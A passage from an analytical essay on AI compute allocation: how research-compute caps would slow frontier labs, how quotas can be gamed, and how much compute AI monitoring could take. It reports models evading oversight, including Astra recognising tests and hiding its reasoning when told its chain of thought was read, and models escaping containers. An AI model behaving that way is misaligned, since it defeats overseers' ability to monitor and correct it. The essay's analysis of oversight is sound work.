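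A simple model gives a rough estimate of what Dean and Larsen's cut would do. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes it from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. The pace of software progress (getting better models from the same amount of training compute) is proportional to

*L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>,

where *L* is research labour, whether by people or AI, and *C* is research compute. If labour stays the same and compute falls from 66% to 20% of the company's total, the pace changes by a factor of

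(20 / 66)<sup>0.45</sup> ≈ 0.58.

Research that would have taken a year would take almost 21 months. The pace would fall much less than compute because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. Halving research compute would slow progress by only 27%. To halve the pace, the company would have to cut capabilities research to about 14% of its compute.

Tadepalli used the formula to question the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's research. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more research compute to match. If researcher productivity and research compute both double, the formula attributes 55% of the gain to AI and 45% to compute, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%. He concludes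 that this favours rules that limit research compute.

He infers what Anthropic did from its incentives, not from records. If extra chips cost much more than its existing ones, Anthropic would have bought fewer, and AI would account for more of the acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But compute for experiments could have grown faster even if compute for the main training runs didn't.

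METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Multiplying this by 0.58 gives 1.1, so a cut on the scale of Dean and Larsen's example would slow Anthropic's progress to roughly its earlier pace.

The factor of 0.58 could be wrong for several reasons. One is that labour would probably fall too, because much of it now comes from AI agents, which run on the compute that the company would be cutting. The factor would be 0.48 if labour fell by 30%, and 0.30 if it fell as much as compute did. Slower progress would also mean weaker agents later, which would reduce labour further.

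The exponents are uncertain too. Greenblatt was considering whether Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive, not measuring how research responds to a cut in compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls such an increase very unlikely. In a 2026 note, METR guesses that Anthropic's overall research would go twice as fast once researchers were 3.5 times as productive. The formula gives almost exactly the same answer, but it is also a guess. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. If progress were proportional to that compute, the factor would again be 0.30.

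The formula also assumes that labour and compute can replace each other to a moderate degree. A team that loses chips might choose its experiments more carefully, or it might have hundreds of ideas it can't test. A more general version of the formula, with the same weights, gives a factor of 0.64 if the two replace each other fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 2) and 0.49 if they don't (an elasticity of 0.5).

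Finally, the model covers only software progress. Companies also improve their AI models by training them with more compute, and a smaller capabilities budget would leave less for the largest training runs. As the company grew, that budget would return to its current size. If total compute tripled each year, 20% of the new total would equal the original 66% after about 13 months, though the company would still be doing less research than it would have done without the cut.

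For a 15% cap, the formula gives a factor of 0.51. That would produce the one-year delay Dean and Larsen estimate if the intelligence explosion would otherwise have started about 13 months after the cap, in early 2028. If it would otherwise have started later, the delay would be longer. Dean and Larsen calculated their estimate separately, but it is at least plausible by this formula.

### Relabelling, quality and rivals

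A company can meet a quota by relabeling its work instead of changing it, and this is particularly easy when the quota is a minimum share for safety. A company that spends 6% of its research compute on safety could reach one third by finding safety benefits in another 27%, without changing any experiment. A limit on capabilities research is more reliable if auditors can keep the reporting error small. Suppose a company reports spending 20% of its compute on capabilities but really spends 26%. The pace would then be 0.66 of what it would have been without the cut, instead of 0.58, so most of the slowdown would remain. The company could also earn money by using the freed chips to serve customers, which makes cheating somewhat less attractive.

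Besides relabelling, a company could cheat by doing forbidden research on chips that nobody is monitoring, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. This would defeat even rules that don't mention compute, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally. Lifland therefore wants companies to provide verified reports of how they use all their compute before anyone agrees on limits. OpenAI's 2023 pledge had no verified report and no clear definition.

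Critics can also object that a percentage doesn't measure the quality of the research. A safety team could meet a target by running the same evaluation ten times, while the experiments on automated alignment research got useful results for less than $1,200 per problem. But a team with too few chips can't test its more ambitious ideas, as happened with Superalignment. A guaranteed share gives researchers the chance to do good work, though somebody still has to judge whether they do it.

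Committing to a share early may not be very wasteful either. Among the fixed shares that Gan tested, choosing one before knowing how well safety research would work lost little, unless safety work also advanced capabilities, which it often does. Dean and Larsen's plan depends less on the quality of safety research, because its main benefit is time. It would slow capabilities even if the additional safety research produced nothing, although people would then have gained little from the delay.

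A cap on capabilities compute has a related weakness, since a company can learn to get more from each chip. A limit on results, such as the perplexity limit that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, would avoid this. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published how its base models' perplexity changed over time. A government could use such a measure to notice that models were improving quickly despite a cap on compute.

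The hardest objection to answer is that rivals may not follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States. If American companies slowed to 58% of their pace and Chinese companies kept to the full American pace, the lead would disappear in about 16 months. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

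ChinaTalk expects a smaller loss, because Chinese companies move faster by following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models and use methods that American companies have already proved. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to follow and would slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs such as compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

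The United States also has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). If the share of American compute used for capabilities research fell from 66% to 20% while China's stayed at 66%, the United States would still have about 2.7 times as much compute for that research as China. This comparison treats each country as one company. Parrack considers that China might pool its chips while American companies couldn't, and that export controls might fail.

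Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. People in Washington told her the United States should get further ahead before it slows down, but none could say how far. If they never settle on a number, they can keep objecting to a slowdown however far ahead American companies are.

A company that cut its research alone would have less leeway. With a three-month lead over its American rivals, it would fall behind them in about seven months at the 0.58 pace. Anthropic had committed to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control, but Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, points out that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned those commitments. thezvi reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei argues more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible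 development is possible, and that this works far better if the company stays at the frontier.

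## Could safety come to use more than half of all AI compute?

A company that splits its compute evenly between customers and research could raise safety's share to one half by using almost twice as much compute to monitor its models as to run them. If it also used half of its research compute for safety, monitoring would need only as much compute as running the models. Companies now do far less of both. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the inference it covers, and safety got about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in July.

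### Predictions of a large or growing share

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has come closest to predicting that safety will use most AI compute. In an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described "one AI agent that's incredible, surrounded by thousands of AI agents, keeping it safe". He said this future "surely is going to happen", and called the idea of an agent running around with nobody watching it "kind of insane".

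If a thousand guards each used as much compute as the agent, they would take 99.9% of the total. If each used a ten-thousandth as much, together they would add 10% to the agent's compute. Huang didn't say how large the guards would be, when they would arrive or which total he had in mind. He was talking about startups that sell AI security, as part of an argument for open models, and his company sells the chips that the guards would run on.

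Huang had made a looser claim in December 2025, that new computing power was going into accuracy, grounding and control (Ticong, 2025, *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan*). His examples were models that break a problem down, check whether an answer is certain and do more research if it isn't. Most people would call this reasoning rather than safety work, and companies pay for it mainly because it gives better answers.

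In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips and that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". He described safety, security and alignment as "becoming almost the bottleneck to development". He gave no percentage for compute, but he said OpenAI had assigned 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. That is a much larger proportion than the 5% to 10% of compute that Mark Chen said had moved to safety.

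Other people want the share to rise but don't predict that it will. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that alignment needs more than one clever idea. He calls for ways to "productively scale up compute" into honesty, monitoring, following users' intent and aligning large groups of agents. The word "productively" matters because a company can always put more chips into safety work but may not learn much from them.

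Joe Carlsmith suggests in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that safety research might need a lot of compute. Working out how to build superintelligence safely could take a huge amount of difficult work, perhaps in a very short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies have effectively admitted they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI is improving itself. AI would then use compute to do the thinking that human researchers do now.

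None of these statements gives a percentage along with a date and a total, and nobody seems to have published a careful forecast of the safety share.

### Will companies really redirect their AI systems to safety?

Michael Dickens doubts that safety will come to use more than half of all AI compute. In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, he looks at plans, including Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, to have AI systems do much of the alignment research once those systems are as capable as people. Companies already employ many human researchers, and most of them work on capabilities. Dickens argues that if it made sense to put most human-level AIs on alignment, it would also make sense to put most human researchers on it now. He expects companies to use their AIs as they use their staff, with a small minority working on safety.

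Today's AI may be far from dangerous, but Dickens doubts that companies will change their priorities when the danger is closer, because they are already behaving recklessly. A company that meant to put safety first later could prove it by doing so now. Dickens also expects the second-placed company to be only a few months behind when the first one builds human-level AI, so the leader would have the same excuse for continuing as it has today.

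The limited evidence mostly fits his prediction. According to Transformer, the number of full-time researchers working on catastrophic risks from AI rose from about 100 to 600 between OpenAI's first GPT model and 2025, but safety was still a small fraction of AI research. At Anthropic, safety probably got a larger share of AI-driven research in July than of research as a whole (12% compared with 6%), but most AI-driven research still went to other work.

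Self-interest could move companies further than Dickens expects. thezvi quotes Joshua Saxe, who sees OpenAI's August pause as self-interested. Models that break out of their containers and sabotage their own usefulness create security problems and legal liability, so no company wants to train them. A company with this motive would keep adding safety compute until the next chip cost more than the damage it prevented, and that point might come well short of half.

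Even a company that took safety very seriously might not need a larger share. One commenter on Dickens's post imagines a company that always gives alignment 5% of its resources. As its AI improves, the same 5% produces far more research, which might be enough for alignment to keep pace with capabilities. The commenter also thinks alignment research depends more on labour than on compute, and that theorists could in principle solve much of the problem without any chips.

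But automation replaces labour with compute. In the earlier example, 16% of a company's researchers work on safety but use only 6% of the compute. If agents replaced the researchers, and running them took half of all research compute, safety would get 16% of that half and 6% of the rest, or 11% overall. Its share would nearly double without any change in the company's priorities, but it could not rise above 16% this way.

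### A simple model of the total share

The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. Let *I* be the compute a company uses for inference and *R* the compute it uses for research. Monitoring adds an overhead *m* to all the inference, and safety gets a share *s* of the research. Safety's share of the company's total compute is then

*S* = (*mI* + *sR*) / (*I* + *R* + *mI*).

Suppose *I* and *R* are both 50 units, *m* is 20% and *s* is 6%. Safety research uses 3 units, and the monitors use another 10, which bring the total to 110 units. Safety's share is therefore 13 / 110, or about 12%.

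This is probably higher than the real share at any leading company, because OpenAI's 20% applies only to the work it monitors. Anthropic's classifiers for customers add about 1%. If *m* is 1%, safety's share of the total is only 3.5%.

Safety takes more than half when

*m* > 1 + (1 − 2*s*)*R* / *I*.

The overhead this requires depends on how the company divides its compute:

| Safety's share of research (*s*) | One third inference, two thirds research | Even split | Three quarters inference, one quarter research |
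|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 276% | 188% | 129% |
| One third | 167% | 133% | 111% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 0% | 50% | 83% |

A company like Anthropic, which leans towards research, would need a higher monitoring overhead to bring safety to half of its compute than a company that mainly serves customers. Most of its compute would go to research, where safety currently gets only 6%. If safety got three quarters of the research compute instead, it would reach half of the company's total compute without any monitoring.

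OpenAI has been moving towards the right of the table. Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, says inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and now takes around half or more. Sam Altman said in August 2025 that most of what OpenAI was building was for inference (Willison, 2025). Patel expects laboratories to resist going much further, because a company that spent most of its compute on inference would be more or less declaring that AI progress had stalled and that training better models was no longer worth the money.

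The model leaves out inference done during research, although OpenAI's 20% mostly comes from this kind of work. If half of research compute is inference and the company monitors it too, the monitors in the example use 15 units instead of 10. Safety's total share rises from 12% to almost 16%, and the monitoring overhead needed for safety to pass half falls from 188% to 125%. Calculating a company's real share therefore requires knowing how much of its research compute is inference.

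Defining safety as loosely as Huang does would also raise its share. In the original example, safety would need another 42 units to reach half of the 110. If the compute that models use to check their own answers counted as safety, that checking would have to take up 84% of the 50 units of ordinary inference. A model that reasons at length before a short answer might come close. At 84%, the company could report that safety used half of its compute without having added any monitors.

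### What could push the share up

More capable monitors would raise *m*. In the earlier example of an agent that reads 40,000 tokens and writes 10,000, a monitor as large as the agent adds 57% if it gives a short verdict and 111% if it also writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Two monitors that write this much reasoning add 222%, which brings safety's share of the total to 54% with an even split and *s* still at 6%. Two careful monitors would therefore be enough for a majority, without Huang's thousands of agents, if they were as large as the agent and read everything.

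A company might want several monitors because one can catch what another misses. If each misses 10% of serious cases and their mistakes are independent, two miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. But monitors trained in similar ways will have some of the same blind spots. Suppose half of each monitor's misses, or 5% of all serious cases, are shared by every monitor, and the rest are independent. A second monitor then reduces the misses from 10% to about 5.3%, and a third reduces them only to about 5.0%. After the second monitor, the company would get more from a different kind of check than from another similar monitor.

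Extra monitors also produce extra alerts, which people have to read. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by thezvi, warns that reviewers get tired of false alarms and stop looking. This already happens in computer security. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, that 71% of them suffer from burnout and that they routinely miss critical signals. If companies can't review more alerts, they have less reason to pay for more monitors.

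More independent agents would also raise *m*. Srikumar and Nguyen report that tools that act on the world, such as by editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They also quote Google as saying of its own agents that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them", though Google gave no figure.

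A shift from chatbots to agents wouldn't be enough by itself. If monitoring adds 1% to the compute used for ordinary conversations and 20% to the compute used for agents' work, *m* rises from about 5% when agents account for a fifth of inference to 20% when they account for all of it. To raise *m* further, the company would have to check each agent more heavily.

Monitoring groups of agents might require more than half of all compute, because each agent's work can look harmless without the others'. Suppose five agents work together, and each has its own full-sized monitor that reads what all five are doing. Each monitor then reads 250,000 tokens instead of the 50,000 from a single agent, and the overhead is 279%. A single monitor that read everything once and gave a verdict on each agent would add only about 57%. A company would have an obvious reason to choose the single monitor, but it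 would then depend on one model's judgement.

Monitoring may also need more compute because models are getting harder to read. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that outside testers of Astra found that it recognised their tests about half the time. When they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. A company could respond with larger monitors, which would raise *m*, but no monitor can read reasoning that the model never wrote. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors trained to read a model's internal signals. Training those monitors would count as research and raise *s*, but running them might use very little compute, as with OpenAI's probes.

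Legal requirements could raise either term. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, which could lead businesses to monitor their agents more, but it doesn't set an amount of compute. Of the legal proposals so far, Dean and Larsen's would change *s* the most, and even their example company gives only about 22% of its compute to safety and classifiers.

Such a law would be hard to pass in the United States. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November elections, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House, which he expects to be very difficult unless Congress weakens the bill. The measures he considers more likely include protecting models from theft, requiring companies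 to report incidents and protecting whistleblowers. These could improve safety a good deal without much effect on how companies divide their chips.

Even some supporters of preparing for a slowdown would probably oppose a law requiring companies to use most of their compute for safety. Fist and colleagues want policies that have only small downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous. A law that took half of a company's compute would fall far short of that standard.

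### What could push it down

The evidence is strongest for monitors that use less compute. In the model with an even split, if *m* fell from 23.7% to about 1%, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers, safety's total share would fall from 13% to 3.5%.

Companies can further reduce the compute they use for monitoring by choosing what to examine. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring an agent that checks loan applications much more closely than one that summarises meetings. They point out that computer-security teams faced the same problem with network traffic and learned to log only a sample, such as one packet in a thousand. If a panel of monitors uses ten times as much compute as the agent, running it on 2% of inference adds 20% to inference compute. The panel would have to examine 19% of inference to add the 188% needed for a majority.

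Restricting what agents can do is another substitute for monitoring. An agent without access to payments can't make a fraudulent one, even if nobody is watching it. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that such limits matter but argue that they work only for failures people can predict. Nobody has measured how much *m* would fall with better restrictions.

Better alignment could reduce both terms, since a company has less reason to watch models that rarely misbehave and fewer problems left to research. Some specialists think the problem is easier than they feared. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes a researcher who left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

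Both changed their minds before the summer's incidents, and Transformer itself says some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Better alignment also doesn't always mean less monitoring, since OpenAI monitors Astra more closely than Sol, which is less well aligned.

thezvi objects to relying on monitoring for a different reason. He regards it as a second line of defence that can't solve the central problem, and fears that a company that leans on it too hard will teach its models to get around it. Anyone who agrees with him would rather see extra compute go into alignment research, which means a higher *s* and not necessarily a higher *m*.

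Competition pushes both terms down. Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back gives its rivals time to release a better model and win its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's safety framework allows it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Rodriguez also says the outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. A company under this much pressure is unlikely to double its compute bill for better monitoring unless it has to.

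Serving customers competes with safety work for the same chips. In June, Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* quoted Brockman as saying that the world won't have enough compute to meet demand. He put the number of agent users at 10 million to 20 million, compared with about a billion for ChatGPT. If agents became as popular as ChatGPT, they would have 50 to 100 times as many users.

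As customers use AI more, *I* grows. If *m* stayed at 20%, more inference would slowly raise safety's total share, but never above 16.7%, the monitors' share when a company only runs inference. The scarcity that comes with this growth matters more, because it makes every monitor more expensive.

If chip rents rose fifteenfold, as Patel considers possible, a chip that could do a software engineer's job would rent for more than $250,000 a year. Supervising its work at an overhead of 188% would cost about $470,000 a year, compared with $31,000 at today's price. Few businesses would pay $470,000 to supervise $250,000 worth of work unless the agent could cause far more than $250,000 in damage.

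### Three scenarios

The scenarios below all assume an even split between inference and research, so that only *m* and *s* change.

With low-compute monitoring, light checks handle nearly everything and research priorities stay the same. With full-sized monitoring, a model as large as the agent reads all inference and gives a short verdict. Safety also gets a third of research compute, in line with the 2024 proposal in *Science*. With double monitoring, two full-sized models reason at length about everything, and half of all research is safety work.

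The last two columns show safety's share of all the world's AI compute if the five leading laboratories all behave the same way and nobody else uses compute for safety. One column puts the laboratories' share of the world's AI compute at 45%, because they used roughly 38% to 51% at the end of 2025. The other puts it at 80%, which OpenAI and Anthropic alone would reach within five years in Epoch AI's naïve illustration.

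| Scenario | *m* | *s* | Share of a company's compute | Share of the world's, if laboratories use 45% | Share of the world's, if laboratories use 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent figures, applied to all inference | 20% | 6% | 12% | 5% | 9% |
| Cheap monitoring | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Full-sized monitoring | 57% | One third | 35% | 16% | 28% |
| Double monitoring | 222% | 50% | 64% | 29% | 52% |

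Full-sized monitoring would be a drastic change, but it would still leave safety well below half of a company's compute. Only double monitoring would give safety a majority. A company that moved from the recent figures to double monitoring with the same number of chips could serve only about half as many customers, and its capabilities research would fall by 72%.

Fast growth would make this easier. Patel estimates that laboratories' compute roughly triples each year. At that rate, the company would need about seven months to serve as many customers as before, and about 14 to restore its capabilities research. It could also avoid cuts by giving safety most of its new chips. Raising safety's share from 12% to half in a year would take 69% of them, and everything else could still grow by 70%. But a rival that left its safety share unchanged would triple its other work in the same year, so companies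 are unlikely to do this without an agreement or a law.

Companies will probably monitor some work more closely than other work, which makes the higher scenarios less likely. Suppose full-sized monitors read the riskiest fifth of inference, while light checks add 1% to the rest. Overall *m* is then about 12%. If safety also gets 12% of research compute, its total share is 11%, slightly below the result for the recent figures. If the riskiest fifth gets double monitoring instead, *m* rises to about 45%, and safety would need 77% of research compute to reach half of the total. A company that reserves its most thorough checks for its riskiest work could therefore have excellent monitoring and still use far less than half of its compute for safety.

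Safety is much further from using a majority of the world's AI compute. If the laboratories use 45% of that compute, their safety work alone can't reach half of the total, even if they do nothing else. If they all used double monitoring, everyone else would still need to use about 38% of their own AI compute for safety to reach half. Much of that compute goes to work such as recommending videos, and it is hard to see why this would need so much monitoring.

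If the laboratories used 80% of the world's AI compute, safety would have to take at least 62.5% of theirs to reach half of the total. That would require an overhead of 317% with *s* at 6%, or 200% if half of research went to safety. The laboratories may never reach 80%, since Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep growing beyond the next few years unless the economy is transformed.

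Some of the monitoring could happen outside the laboratories. The security startups in Huang's prediction would run their guards on their own chips or their customers', so that compute would count towards the world's total but not any laboratory's. If businesses used agents for most of their work and hired other companies' agents to monitor those agents, safety could take a large share of the world's compute while the share within the laboratories hardly changed.
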